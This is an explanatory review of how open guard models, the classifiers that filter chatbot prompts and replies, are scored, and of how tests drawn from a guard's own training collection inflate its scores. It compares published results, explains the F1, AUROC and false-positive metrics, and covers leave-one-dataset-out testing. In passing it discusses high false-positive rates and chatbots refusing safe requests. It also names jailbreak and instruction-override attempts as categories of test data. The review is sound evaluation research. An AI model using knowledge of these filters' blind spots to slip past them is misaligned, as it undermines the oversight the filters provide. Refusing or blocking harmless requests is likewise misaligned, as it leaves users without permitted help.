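# Inflated in-distribution scores in the evaluation of open guard models

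## What a guard model does and how it is scored

A guard model is a classifier that labels a prompt to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, as safe or unsafe. A company that runs a chatbot uses the guard as a filter. If the guard flags a prompt, the chatbot never answers it, and if the guard flags a reply, the user gets a refusal instead. Most guards are modestly sized language models that developers have fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples) for this task. An open guard is one whose weights anyone can download. Meta released Llama Guard in December 2023, and later open guards include WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, ShieldGemma from Google, the Aegis guards from NVIDIA and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba. Guards from these families are still common baselines. *PGuard* (2026), for example, compares its own guard, which works from signals inside the chatbot, with WildGuard, Llama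 Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard.

Developers argue for a new guard by reporting its scores on public test sets. The usual score is F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when the guard catches most harmful items and raises few false alarms. Some of those test sets come from the same collection as the guard's training data. A guard can score very well on them and much worse on prompts that somebody else collected, and a reader who sees only the first score can't detect the difference.

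### What goes in and what comes out

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) set a pattern that many later guards follow. The model's input has four parts: a numbered list of harm categories with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the chatbot's, the conversation itself, and the format for the answer. The model then writes "safe" or "unsafe" as its first word. After "unsafe" it adds a line with the codes of the violated categories.

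Other guards produce different outputs. Rao, Han and colleagues trained WildGuard on top of the Mistral-7B model (*WildGuard*, 2024). It answers three yes-or-no questions in one pass: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal, and whether the reply is harmful. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard with a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on the context or on whose rules apply. A streaming version scores a reply token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the chatbot writes it, so that an operator can stop the reply midway.

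Judging prompts and judging replies are separate tasks. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) defines prompt classification as estimating p(Y | X), the probability of label Y given the user's text X. Response classification estimates p(Y | X, R), where R is the chatbot's reply, so the guard's input includes both the prompt and the reply. The two labels often differ. For example, if a user asks for something dangerous and the chatbot declines, the prompt is unsafe and the reply is safe.

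In *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), annotators labelled whole conversations, so a polite refusal to a harmful request was labelled "unsafe". A guard trained on those labels reached an F1 of 0.511 on the replies in WildGuard's test set. The F1 rose to 0.753 when three language models voted on a separate label for each reply in the conversations marked unsafe.

### From token scores to a verdict

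A language model does not produce a probability of harm. At each step it produces a raw score, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and only two of those matter here. Write s for the logit of "safe" and u for the logit of "unsafe". The standard conversion, which Liu and colleagues set out, throws away the rest of the vocabulary and rescales the two:

p(unsafe) = exp(u) / (exp(s) + exp(u))

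If the "unsafe" logit u is 2.0 and the "safe" logit s is 0.5, then p(unsafe) is about 0.82. Only the difference between the logits matters, so 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability.

The verdict depends on the threshold, the score above which the output counts as "unsafe". The example, with a score of 0.82, is unsafe at a threshold of 0.5 and safe at 0.9. Someone who reads only the word the guard writes is in effect using a threshold of 0.5. A score of 0.82 doesn't necessarily mean that the guard is right 82% of the time when it gives that score. That depends on its calibration.

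Older moderation services, such as OpenAI's, give a score for each category of harm but no overall score. For these services, Inan and colleagues used the highest category score as the score for "unsafe".

An operator can only block or allow a text, so scoring a guard with three labels requires deciding whether the middle label counts as safe or unsafe. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) ran 14 open guards on 79,331 texts and scored the 4-billion-parameter Qwen guard both ways. With "controversial" counted as unsafe, it caught 84% of the harmful texts, and 69% of what it flagged was harmful. With "controversial" counted as safe, it caught 47%, and 89% of what it flagged was harmful. The paper ranks guards by the share of harmful texts they catch, which puts the Qwen guard first under the first scoring and tenth under the second.

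### The datasets that recur

A handful of public datasets turn up in one guard evaluation after another.

- WildGuardMix, from Rao and colleagues, has about 92,000 labelled items, most of them prompts and replies that language models wrote. Its test split, WildGuardTest, carries 5,299 human labels across the three WildGuard tasks.
- Aegis comes from Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2024), in *AEGIS*. They took prompts from Anthropic's public data on harmlessness, generated replies with a Mistral model, and had annotators label about 26,000 items. Ambiguous items got the label "Needs Caution".
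- Aegis 2.0 is the successor, with 34,248 items, of which 1,984 form the test split.
- BeaverTails, from Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, has safety labels for 333,963 question-and-answer pairs over 14 categories of harm. The annotators judged each pair as a unit, so a good answer can neutralise a bad question. Only 16,851 distinct prompts lie behind all those pairs.
- ToxicChat, from Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, has 10,166 prompts that real users typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. About 7% are toxic.
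- OpenAI Moderation is a set of 1,680 texts, from web pages and language models, that Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, labelled under OpenAI's own categories.
- HarmBench began as a test of chatbots. *HarmBench* (2024) compares methods of attacking them and measures how reliably they refuse. Guard developers borrow its prompts, all of them harmful, and a set of replies to them.
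- XSTest looks for the opposite mistake. *XSTest* (2023) collects safe requests that resemble unsafe ones on the surface, such as how to blow up a balloon, together with the failures of chatbots that refuse them. Rao and colleagues later added labelled replies.

These collections are not fully independent. Aegis, Aegis 2.0, BeaverTails, part of WildGuardMix and Llama Guard's unreleased training data all draw prompts from material that Anthropic published.

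### Training splits and test splits

A developer uses a dataset's training split to adjust the model's weights and holds back the test split for scoring. Of the datasets above, WildGuardMix, both versions of Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat have a training split, while OpenAI Moderation, HarmBench and XSTest are only for testing.

Developers usually split a dataset at random. Inan and colleagues labelled 13,997 prompts and replies and split them three to one between training and evaluation. Lin and colleagues split ToxicChat into two random halves. If the dataset has no duplicates, a random split keeps the guard from being graded on items it was trained on. It also makes the two parts resemble each other in every other respect, since the prompts have the same sources and the annotators followed the same instructions.

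An in-distribution test set is drawn from the same data collection, by the same process, as the training data. An out-of-distribution test set is gathered or labelled by a different process. Some guard papers use "on-policy" and "off-policy" for a narrower distinction, based on whether the test labels follow the harm categories the guard was trained on.

Lin and colleagues showed early on how much the distinction can matter. They trained copies of the same small language model, RoBERTa, on six older toxicity datasets, most of which did not come from chatbot conversations, and scored each copy on the ToxicChat test half. The best of the six reached an F1 of 0.516, while a copy trained on all six datasets reached 0.427. A copy trained on ToxicChat's own training half reached 0.721. Markov and colleagues had already found at OpenAI that models trained on public datasets did poorly on the company's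 live traffic.

Whether a test is in-distribution depends on the guard as well as on the test. In the Aegis 2.0 paper, Ghosh and colleagues mark XSTest as in-domain for WildGuard, even though XSTest has no training split. This is presumably because Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuard's safe training prompts on XSTest's categories and used the same group of language models to generate both the XSTest replies and WildGuard's training replies. The XSTest items are much less similar to Llama Guard's training data.

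### The scores

Take a test set of 1,000 prompts, 400 of them harmful. A guard flags 400 prompts, and 340 of those really are harmful.

| | Guard flags it | Guard lets it pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 340 | 60 | 400 |
| Safe | 60 | 540 | 600 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 340 out of 400, or 0.85. Recall is the share of harmful items that the guard flags, which is also 340 out of 400. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and is also 0.85. F1 is closer to the smaller of the two, so a guard with perfect precision but very low recall still gets a low F1. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of safe items that the guard flags, here 60 out of 600, or 10%.

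The scores above treat "unsafe" as the class to be found, so the F1 is the unsafe-class F1. If "safe" is the class to be found instead, precision and recall are both 540 out of 600, and F1 is 0.90. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two classes' F1 scores, here 0.875. Papers that report macro-F1 therefore give a different number for the same verdicts than papers that report unsafe-class F1.

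F1 leaves out the 540 safe prompts that passed, so it can stay almost the same when the FPR changes a lot. Suppose a more aggressive guard flags 500 of the same prompts and catches 380 of the harmful ones. Its precision is 0.76, its recall 0.95 and its F1 0.84, almost unchanged, but its FPR is 20%, double the first guard's. People would notice that difference on a service where nearly all users are harmless. The counts that Harsh and colleagues give for the Qwen guard, in its stricter reading, work out to an F1 of 0.76 and an FPR of about 46%. This high FPR can't be inferred from the F1 alone, though it may not carry over to chatbot prompts because all the safe texts come from one source of web text.

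The choice of verdict rule can also inflate an average. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the 8-billion-parameter guard a mean F1 of 90.0 (out of 100) over seven English prompt benchmarks, against 85.8 for WildGuard and 87.0 for the guard PolyGuard. For each benchmark, that mean uses whichever treatment of "controversial" scored better, as the Qwen Team says under the table. On ToxicChat the loose mode gets 82.8 and the strict mode 68.9, while on Aegis the strict mode gets 91.4 and the loose mode 76.0. If either mode is used for all seven benchmarks, the mean is about 86, slightly below PolyGuard's. An operator facing unfamiliar traffic has to pick a mode without test labels.

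Two other measures don't require choosing a threshold. Both need the guard's scores, so they are unavailable for a system that returns only a verdict. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots recall against FPR as the threshold varies. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and guessing gives a value equal to the share of harmful items in the test set. F1 also depends on that share, so AUPRC and F1 are hard to compare across test sets with different shares of harmful items.

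A guard can have a good AUPRC and a poor F1 on the same data. In 2024, Ghosh and colleagues ran the original Llama Guard on the Aegis test set and got an AUPRC of 0.930 but an F1 of only 0.62. After they fine-tuned it on Aegis data, with "Needs Caution" counted as unsafe, the AUPRC rose only to 0.941, while the F1 rose to 0.85. The original model already ranked the items quite well, and most of the gain in F1 came from moving the line between safe and unsafe to where the Aegis annotators had put it.

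In Llama Guard's first published results, Inan and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.945 on prompts from its own test split, 0.847 on OpenAI Moderation and 0.626 on ToxicChat. The three sets differ in where the text came from, what counts as harmful and how much of it is harmful. Any of these differences could lower the score even if the guard learned its task well. It is therefore unclear how well a high F1 on a guard's own test split predicts its performance on other data.

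## Guards tested on data from their own training collection

Training a guard takes thousands of labelled prompts, and each team usually has its own definition of a harmful prompt. Most teams therefore build their own collection, or adapt someone else's, and use it for both training and testing.

### How one collection becomes a training set and a benchmark

To build the dataset for Meta's first Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues took only the first human message from each conversation in Anthropic's public harmlessness data. One of Meta's internal Llama models wrote replies to these prompts, some cooperative and some refusing. Meta's red team (staff who probe models for weaknesses) then used a rule book with six harm categories to label every prompt and reply as safe or unsafe and choose its category. A random three-to-one split of these items left about 10,500 for training and 3,500 for testing.

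Meta did not release its test items, but other teams publish theirs, and other researchers then use them to benchmark guards in general. WildGuardTest became a benchmark this way. Rao and colleagues had language models write harmful prompts in 13 risk categories and harmless prompts on similar subjects, then used an automated tool to turn many of them into adversarial versions. A group of models answered many of the prompts, once with an instruction to comply and once with an instruction to refuse. GPT-4 labelled the results, and the team discarded or relabelled items that had not come out as intended. This pipeline supplied 71,879 of WildGuard's 86,759 training items, or 83%. The rest are logs of real chats, prompts from older hand-written datasets and some extra replies from GPT-4.

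For the test, Rao and colleagues set aside 1,725 prompt-reply pairs from the same pipeline, and none from the chat logs or the older datasets. Three people labelled each pair, and the team kept the majority label. It then ran GPT-4 on the test and rechecked every item where GPT-4's label differed from the human one.

The human labels make WildGuardTest a better test than a random split would have been. On a sample of 500 training items, GPT-4's labels matched the human majority for 92% of prompts but only 82% of replies, so a guard that copied GPT-4's labelling would lose points on the human-labelled test. However, the test prompts come from the same generators that produced most of the training set, and a guard may have learned to recognise their style.

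Human annotators agreed only moderately on the labels. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.55 for prompts and 0.50 for replies. Some of the errors any guard makes on this test are therefore on cases that people also found hard to label.

### The developers' scores

The table below compares each guard's score on its own collection with its scores on other collections. Scores are F1 on prompts, from 0 to 1, unless marked otherwise. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reran WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (NVIDIA's guard trained on Aegis 2.0) on the same tests, and their scores come from that report. The training data listed for the later Llama Guards comes from *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models. The last row comes from *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues,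 2026). A dash marks a guard with no public test set from its own training collection.

| Guard | Training data | Own test and score | Outside tests and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | About 10,500 items: Anthropic's prompts, Meta's replies and labels | Held-back quarter, AUPRC: prompts 0.945, replies 0.953 | AUPRC: OpenAI Moderation 0.847, ToxicChat 0.626 |
| Aegis guard, stricter version (2024) | Aegis training split, on top of Llama Guard | Aegis test: 0.85 | XSTest replies: 0.528 |
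| WildGuard (2024) | 86,759 items of WildGuardMix | WildGuardTest: prompts 0.889, replies 0.754 | OpenAI Moderation 0.721, ToxicChat 0.708 |
| Llama Guard 3 (2024) | Anthropic's prompts and in-house data | – | WildGuardTest 0.764, OpenAI Moderation 0.795, ToxicChat 0.538 |
| Llama Guard 4 (2025) | In-house data | – | WildGuardTest 0.730, OpenAI Moderation 0.735, ToxicChat 0.513 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 (2025) | Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 test: prompts 0.868, replies 0.876 | WildGuardTest 0.816, OpenAI Moderation 0.810, ToxicChat 0.756 |
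| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict mode (2025) | 1.19 million in-house items | Chinese test on political topics: prompts 0.886, replies 0.904 | WildGuardTest 0.889, OpenAI Moderation 0.688, ToxicChat 0.689 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety (2026) | A mixture that includes a descendant of Aegis 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 test: prompts 0.86, replies 0.85 | WildGuardTest 0.85, XSTest 0.85 |

Two other early guards, MD-Judge and the moderation model released with BeaverTails, classify only replies, so prompt tests such as ToxicChat don't suit them. Harsh and colleagues ran MD-Judge on their pooled set of public data anyway. MD-Judge scored an F1 of 0.720, close to WildGuard's 0.734 and far above Llama Guard 4's 0.468.

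ToxicChat is a harder test than WildGuardTest for nearly every guard, partly because so few of its prompts are harmful. The drop in a guard's score between the two therefore doesn't measure inflation alone. WildGuard scores 0.18 lower on ToxicChat and Qwen3Guard 0.20 lower, but Llama Guard 4 scores 0.22 lower even though, as far as anyone outside Meta knows, it didn't train on WildGuardMix.

### Comparing guards on the same test

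Other models' scores on the same tests help show how much of a guard's drop comes from differences in test difficulty. Inan and colleagues compared Llama Guard with two commercial moderation services, OpenAI's service and Google's Perspective API. Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.32 lower on ToxicChat than on its own test. OpenAI's service scored 0.18 lower and Perspective 0.20 lower, although neither had trained on Meta's collection. More than half of Llama Guard's drop therefore seems to come from differences between the tests.

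Llama Guard outscored OpenAI's moderation service by 0.181 on its own test set, but by only 0.038 on ToxicChat. On OpenAI's own moderation set, it scored slightly lower than the service, 0.847 to 0.856.

A guard's lead on its own test still overstates its advantage, because its developers chose which harms the test covers. For guns and illegal weapons, Llama Guard's AUPRC on its own prompts was 0.798, against 0.035 and 0.054 for the two commercial services. Neither service had such a category, so these numbers mostly reflect what the services were built to look for. The Chinese political test in the Qwen row is a more extreme example. It follows a category in Alibaba's safety policy, and Qwen3Guard scored 0.886 on the prompts, against 0.483 for PolyGuard, the strongest rival, and 0.178 for WildGuard.

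So three things go into a score: how hard the test is, how capable the guard is, and what the guard gains from having trained on the same collection. Comparing two guards on one test removes the first. To separate the other two, one needs the same pair of guards on several tests, including some that neither team made. As a rough model, write

F(g, t) ≈ a(g) − d(t) + h(g, t)

where a is the guard's general ability, d the difficulty of the test, and h the advantage from a shared collection, which is zero on outside tests. WildGuard and Nemotron Safety Guard V2 make a good pair, because each has a public test from its own collection and the Qwen Team ran both guards on both tests.

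| Prompt test | WildGuard | Nemotron V2 | WildGuard's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest (WildGuard's own) | 0.889 | 0.816 | +0.073 |
| Aegis 2.0 (Nemotron's own) | 0.807 | 0.868 | −0.061 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.721 | 0.810 | −0.089 |
| ToxicChat | 0.708 | 0.756 | −0.048 |

Each guard scores higher than the other on the test from its own training collection, WildGuard on WildGuardTest and Nemotron on Aegis 2.0. On the two outside tests, Nemotron leads by an average of about 0.07, which is the model's estimate of the difference in ability. Relative to that baseline, WildGuard gains about 0.14 on its own test, while Nemotron's lead on Aegis 2.0 is no larger than its lead elsewhere. Choosing between the guards by WildGuardTest alone would therefore favor WildGuard, which does worse on the other three tests.

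The model is crude, and reply scores don't follow the same pattern. On replies, WildGuard trails Nemotron by 0.021 on WildGuard's own test but leads on four of the five tests that come from neither collection. Nemotron leads by 0.044 on replies from Aegis 2.0, its own collection. So for replies, Nemotron seems to have an advantage on its own data, and WildGuard shows none. I don't expect a fixed discount for in-distribution scores to work.

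Some developers build a guard by training an existing one further, which allows a cleaner before-and-after comparison. Ghosh and colleagues built their 2024 Aegis guards this way from the original Llama Guard. The stricter version, which counts "Needs Caution" as unsafe, made the large gain in F1 on the Aegis test described earlier. Rao and colleagues tested the same models on the replies they had added to XSTest, where the original Llama Guard scored 0.820, the stricter Aegis guard 0.528 and the more permissive one 0.604. Training on Aegis therefore improved the stricter guard's score on Aegis but lowered it on another group's data.

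Training doesn't always have this effect. Singh and colleagues report scores for Gemma 3-4B, the general-purpose model underneath Nemotron 3.5, before any safety training. On prompts, training raised the score by 0.05 on both Aegis 2.0 and XSTest and by 0.04 on WildGuardTest. On replies, it raised the score by 0.08 on Aegis 2.0 and by more on the other two. One possible reason is that the training mixture was broad, combining material derived from Aegis with new human-labelled data, synthetic data and examples of operators' custom policies.

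The untrained model is also a useful check on very high scores. Nemotron 3.5 scores 0.97 on prompts from the multilingual test Aegis Adapted, its best result on any prompt test in the paper. Untrained Gemma scores 0.90 on the same prompts, and PolyGuard scores 0.96.

These comparisons all depend on one team running every guard the same way. WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat is 0.708 in the Qwen Team's run and 0.435 in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, September 2026). Llama Guard 3's is 0.538 in the first run and 0.299 in the second. On OpenAI Moderation the two runs agree to within 0.01 for both guards, so the discrepancy is specific to ToxicChat. A different release of the dataset or a different input format could explain it, but the cause is unclear. WildGuard scores higher than Llama Guard 3 on ToxicChat in both runs, which suggests that the ranking of guards within a run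 is more reliable than the scores themselves.

### A recent example: Nemotron and Qwen3Guard

Oblakov and colleagues at HiveTraceLab scored their own small guard for Russian and English alongside 34 others, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. They mark the Nemotron guard's Aegis scores with a warning because its training data derives partly from Aegis 2.0.

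| Test (F1) | Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 prompts | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Aegis 2.0 replies | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| ToxicChat | 0.51 | 0.58 |

On Aegis 2.0 prompts, the Nemotron guard has the highest score of the 15 guards in the main comparison. Its lead over Qwen3Guard is 0.01 on about 2,000 prompts, which could easily be chance, and on ToxicChat it is 0.07 behind. Its score for replies leaves out 36 of 852 items on which it gave no usable verdict.

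A buyer who saw only the Aegis 2.0 columns would rate the two guards equal or choose Nemotron. Across all 19 groups of tests, Qwen3Guard is slightly ahead, 0.7258 to 0.7119. The example shows that a guard's lead on its own collection can disappear or reverse on a test from elsewhere. It doesn't prove that training on Aegis caused the difference, because the two guards also follow different rules and Alibaba hasn't disclosed what is in Qwen3Guard's 1.19 million training items.

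### A ranking with and without in-house tests

HiveTraceLab's own guard, HiveTraceGuard-Pro, raises the same issue for a whole ranking. Oblakov and colleagues rank the 35 guards by an aggregate score. Each dataset's score is the harmonic mean of the share of safe items the guard passes and the share of harmful items it catches, or only the second share if every item is harmful. They average these scores within each of the 19 groups and then take the geometric mean of the group averages.

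Sixteen of the 19 groups are public benchmarks. HiveTraceLab assembled the other three: ordinary Russian prompts and replies, Russian prompts with distorted text, and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. The team used its Russian robustness data to decide which changes to its guard to keep, and its audit found some of the override attempts in the guard's training data. HiveTraceGuard-Pro ranks third across all 19 groups and fifth when the three in-house groups are excluded.

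| Guard | All 19 groups | 16 public groups | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 0.7641 | 0.7467 | −0.0174 |
| SingGuard-2B | 0.7552 | 0.7425 | −0.0127 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.7432 | 0.7153 | −0.0279 |
| Shieldstral-1.0-3B | 0.7420 | 0.7281 | −0.0139 |
| OpenGuardrails-Text-2510 | 0.7379 | 0.7369 | −0.0010 |

All five guards score lower without the in-house groups, so those groups were easier than the public ones. HiveTraceGuard-Pro's score falls the most, by 0.0279, which is 0.0105 more than the next largest fall. That difference is small, but the scores near the top of the table are so close that it moves HiveTraceGuard-Pro down two places. With the in-house groups included, it led Shieldstral by only 0.0012, and Oblakov and colleagues warn against treating an order that close as stable.

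Dropping the three in-house groups removes the advantage HiveTraceLab's guard gets from being tested on its developer's own data. But HiveTraceLab built the guard for Russian traffic, and those groups are where the comparison tests Russian most heavily. An operator with Russian users would want a Russian test that HiveTraceLab had no part in making.

### How an outside test stops being outside

Later developers train guards on published collections, and Aegis 2.0 is the best-documented case. NVIDIA also distributes this English dataset as the Nemotron Content Safety Dataset V2. *CultureGuard* (2025) describes how a team turned it into the multilingual Nemotron-Safety-Guard-Dataset-v3, which has 386,661 samples in nine languages and keeps the same harm categories. NVIDIA tuned Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B-v3 on the multilingual dataset, according to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), and Singh and colleagues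 list that dataset among the sources for Nemotron 3.5. The "Aegis Adapted" test on which Nemotron 3.5 scores 0.97 presumably comes from the same line of data.

Guard developers also train on data collected by competing teams. WildGuard's training set includes prompts from the older datasets behind the Aegis training split. That may help explain why WildGuard scores 0.894 on the first Aegis test in the Qwen Team's run, slightly above its score on WildGuardTest and well above the 0.814 of NVIDIA's own Nemotron V2. HiveTraceLab trained on WildGuardMix, both in English and in a Russian translation, so Oblakov and colleagues say that WildGuardTest is not an independent check on their guard. *TRACE* lists a 2026 guard, Octopus, trained on S-Eval, a safety benchmark that Oblakov and colleagues use as a test.

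A test set can be in-distribution for a guard even if the guard was never trained on the test items. For example, WildGuardTest is in-distribution for a guard trained on the training split of WildGuardMix. Leakage of test items into the training data is a separate problem.

A guard's release date therefore matters when reading a comparison. When Rao and colleagues published WildGuardTest in June 2024, it was an outside test for every guard already released. For a guard released in 2026, the reader has to check the training data, which is often impossible. *TRACE* lists the training data for Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's open guard only as "in-house data". The Qwen Team says that it expanded seed prompts with language models but doesn't say where the seeds came from. Nobody outside the companies can tell which public tests are outside tests for these guards.

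When evaluators know that a guard's training data overlaps with a benchmark, they can at least report the affected scores separately. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) ran four guards on six safety benchmarks with about 200 items each. WildGuard and Aegis were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks of the same names, so the paper reports those results separately.

### What an own-collection test is good for

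Inan and colleagues deliberately tested Llama Guard on data from its own training collection. They argued that no two moderation tools shared a list of harms, so a test under someone else's rules can't separate mistakes from disagreements about policy. They used their own test set to measure how well the guard had learned Meta's rules, and public test sets to measure how well it adapted to other people's rules.

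Testing a guard on data from its own training collection is useful, first, for checking that training worked. Oblakov and colleagues compared their guard with the 0.6-billion-parameter base model it was trained from. The base model missed 93% of the harmful prompts in their Russian robustness set, and the guard missed 11%. The prompt and scoring set-up also differed between the two, so the gain isn't due to training alone. If the guard had done badly on data so similar to its training data, there would have been a problem with the labels, the input format or the training run.

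A test from the same collection can also show which parts of its safety policy the guard failed to learn. Llama Guard's overall AUPRC on prompts was 0.945, but it scored only 0.692 on sexual content, compared with 0.927 on criminal planning. The whole collection had 283 prompts about sexual content and 3,915 about criminal planning, so adding more examples of sexual content would have been an obvious thing to try.

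If the test items are a random sample from some source of prompts, and nobody has used them to make choices about the guard, then the error rate on the test is an unbiased estimate of the error rate on new prompts from that source. The standard error is √(e(1 − e)/n), where e is the error rate and n is the number of test items. With a 10% error rate on 3,500 items, the standard error is about half a percentage point, so the true rate is very likely between 9% and 11%. An outside test of the same size estimates the error rate on a different source with equal precision.

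Testing a guard on held-out data from its training source gives a company the estimate it wants if that source is its own traffic. The company can sample its logs, label them under its own policy, train on most of them and test on the rest. Oblakov and colleagues recommend that operators estimate errors on data resembling their own traffic. The estimate is less useful for a public collection, because the source is often a pipeline. WildGuardTest estimates performance on further prompts from the models and tools that Rao and colleagues used, which are not the source of any chatbot's traffic.

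Held-out scores can also be inflated once a team uses the test to choose between versions of a guard. Oblakov and colleagues say that three of their four held-out sets influenced such decisions and that the scores on them may be optimistic. They kept the fourth out of development and ran the finished guard on it once. It has 156 Russian prompts, all attempts to manipulate a chatbot, each with a reply. The guard caught 91% of the prompts, in line with the earlier sets, but flagged 40 of the 71 safe replies. That is a false-positive rate of 56%, against 4% on the Russian robustness set and 19% on Aegis 2.0. Many of these replies are chatbots staying in character during role-play, which plausibly explains the jump. The sample is small, but the 95% interval for the rate starts at 45%, far above the rates on the development sets.

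## Leaving a whole dataset out of training: how far scores fall and why

An operator usually wants to know a guard's error rate on prompts from outside its training datasets. One way to estimate it is to train a classifier on several datasets and test it on another that was left out of training entirely. Hate-speech researchers ran similar tests years before guard models existed, and the scores fell substantially.

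### Cross-dataset tests in hate-speech detection

Most papers on hate-speech detection tested a classifier on a held-out part of the dataset it was trained on. From 2018 on, several teams also tested classifiers on datasets they had not been trained on, which is called cross-dataset evaluation. *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021) reviews these studies. In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues trained two kinds of neural network on Twitter datasets. Both lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 (out of 100) on a different Twitter dataset, even though one of them had beaten earlier models on six datasets. In 2019, Swamy and colleagues ran cross-dataset tests with BERT, a pretrained language model that many text classifiers of the time were built on. Across four datasets, the loss ranged from 2 to 30 points.

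Leaks between training and test data also inflated some of the original scores. Arango and colleagues (2020) retested two systems that had the best results on one Twitter dataset, and the scores fell by about 30 points on another dataset. One system's developers had extracted features from the training and test posts together. The other system's developers had duplicated posts from the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could land in both the training and test sets.

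How far a classifier's score falls depends on the pair of datasets. Swamy and colleagues found that classifiers trained on two of their datasets did well on each other's data, and the creators of those datasets had used similar search terms to find posts. Wiegand and colleagues (2019) found a group of three datasets whose classifiers scored above 70 on each other's data, while pairing any of the three with a dataset outside the group gave scores of about 60 or less. Yin and Zubiaga found no consistent explanation of what makes a training set transfer well. Some studies credited a high share of abusive posts, but Wiegand and colleagues credited explicit abuse and less biased sampling, and two of their best training sets had the smallest shares of abusive posts.

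The fall in scores is better understood in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, because researchers knew the cue and could test it on other datasets. Crowd workers wrote the second sentence of each pair in the SNLI dataset, and their habits left clues to the answer. Words like "never" often marked a contradiction. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark*, trained a classifier that saw only the second sentence, which should make the task impossible. It reached 66.9% accuracy on SNLI, where always guessing the most common answer gives 32.8%. On 14 other datasets it averaged 45.8%, slightly below the 47.1% from guessing. BERT, which saw both sentences, fell from 90.6% to 62.2%.

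Scores can also fall for reasons other than cues like this. In *Latent Feature-based Data Splits to Improve Generalisation Evaluation*, Züfle, Dankers and Titov (2023) produced a large drop within a single dataset. They fine-tuned a language model on 22,317 Reddit comments and grouped the comments by how similar the model's internal representations of them were. They then used whole groups that were far from the rest as the test set, keeping the share of hateful comments the same in training and test. F1 on the hateful class was about 82 with a random split, but mostly between 0 and 25 with this one. The labelling rules and the share of hateful comments didn't change, so neither can explain the fall, which happened because the training data had few comments like the test ones. The split is designed to approximate a worst case, and the researchers found no single surface property, such as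 a type of vocabulary, that predicted how hard a split would be.

### The leave-one-dataset-out procedure

Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO) turns cross-dataset testing into a routine. With K labelled datasets, D_1 to D_K, it goes as follows:

1. Pick one dataset, D_i, and remove every item in it from the training data.
2. Train a new classifier on the other K − 1 datasets.
3. Score that classifier on D_i.
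4. Repeat until each dataset has been the one left out.

In symbols,

LODO_i = Metric(f trained on all datasets except D_i, D_i)

The usual alternative is cross-validation. In the five-fold version, the researcher shuffles all the items together, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. Every dataset appears in both training and test data, so cross-validation is an in-distribution test.

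Unlike running a finished guard on someone else's benchmark, comparing LODO and cross-validation scores on the same test items cancels out the difficulty term in the previous section's rough model. The remaining difference is the benefit of having trained on the dataset. That benefit can come from a spurious cue, as in SNLI, or from real knowledge about a kind of harm that the other datasets don't contain.

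The drawback of LODO is that it needs K separate training runs, one for each held-out dataset. Each run takes minutes for a small classifier but is expensive for a guard with billions of parameters, and outsiders can't do it at all if the developer hasn't released the training data.

### Fomin's experiment

Fomin (2026), who works at the security company Zenity, applied LODO to classifiers that detect malicious prompts in *When Benchmarks Lie*. These classifiers are probes, small models that read the internal activations of a larger language model, and not released guard models. "Malicious" also has a broader meaning here than "unsafe" has for most guards. It covers requests for harmful content as well as attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, extract hidden information, or plant instructions in an email or document that the chatbot will read.

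The benchmark has 18 datasets and about 105,000 items, 47% of them malicious. Fomin capped most datasets at 10,000 items. For the leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) runs, he merged a small dataset with a larger one for the same task, leaving 17. Six are entirely malicious, including HarmBench and AdvBench (a list of harmful requests). Five are entirely harmless, including Enron emails and the instruction collections Dolly and OpenOrca. The other six contain both classes.

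Fomin ran a language model on each prompt and saved the activations at the last token of the user's message. For Llama-3.1-8B, these are 4,096 numbers from the final layer. The probe is a logistic regression that multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability. The language model stays unchanged. Fomin repeated the experiment with three other language models, choosing for each the layer that did best under LODO.

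| Language model under the probe | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, LODO | Gap reported (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
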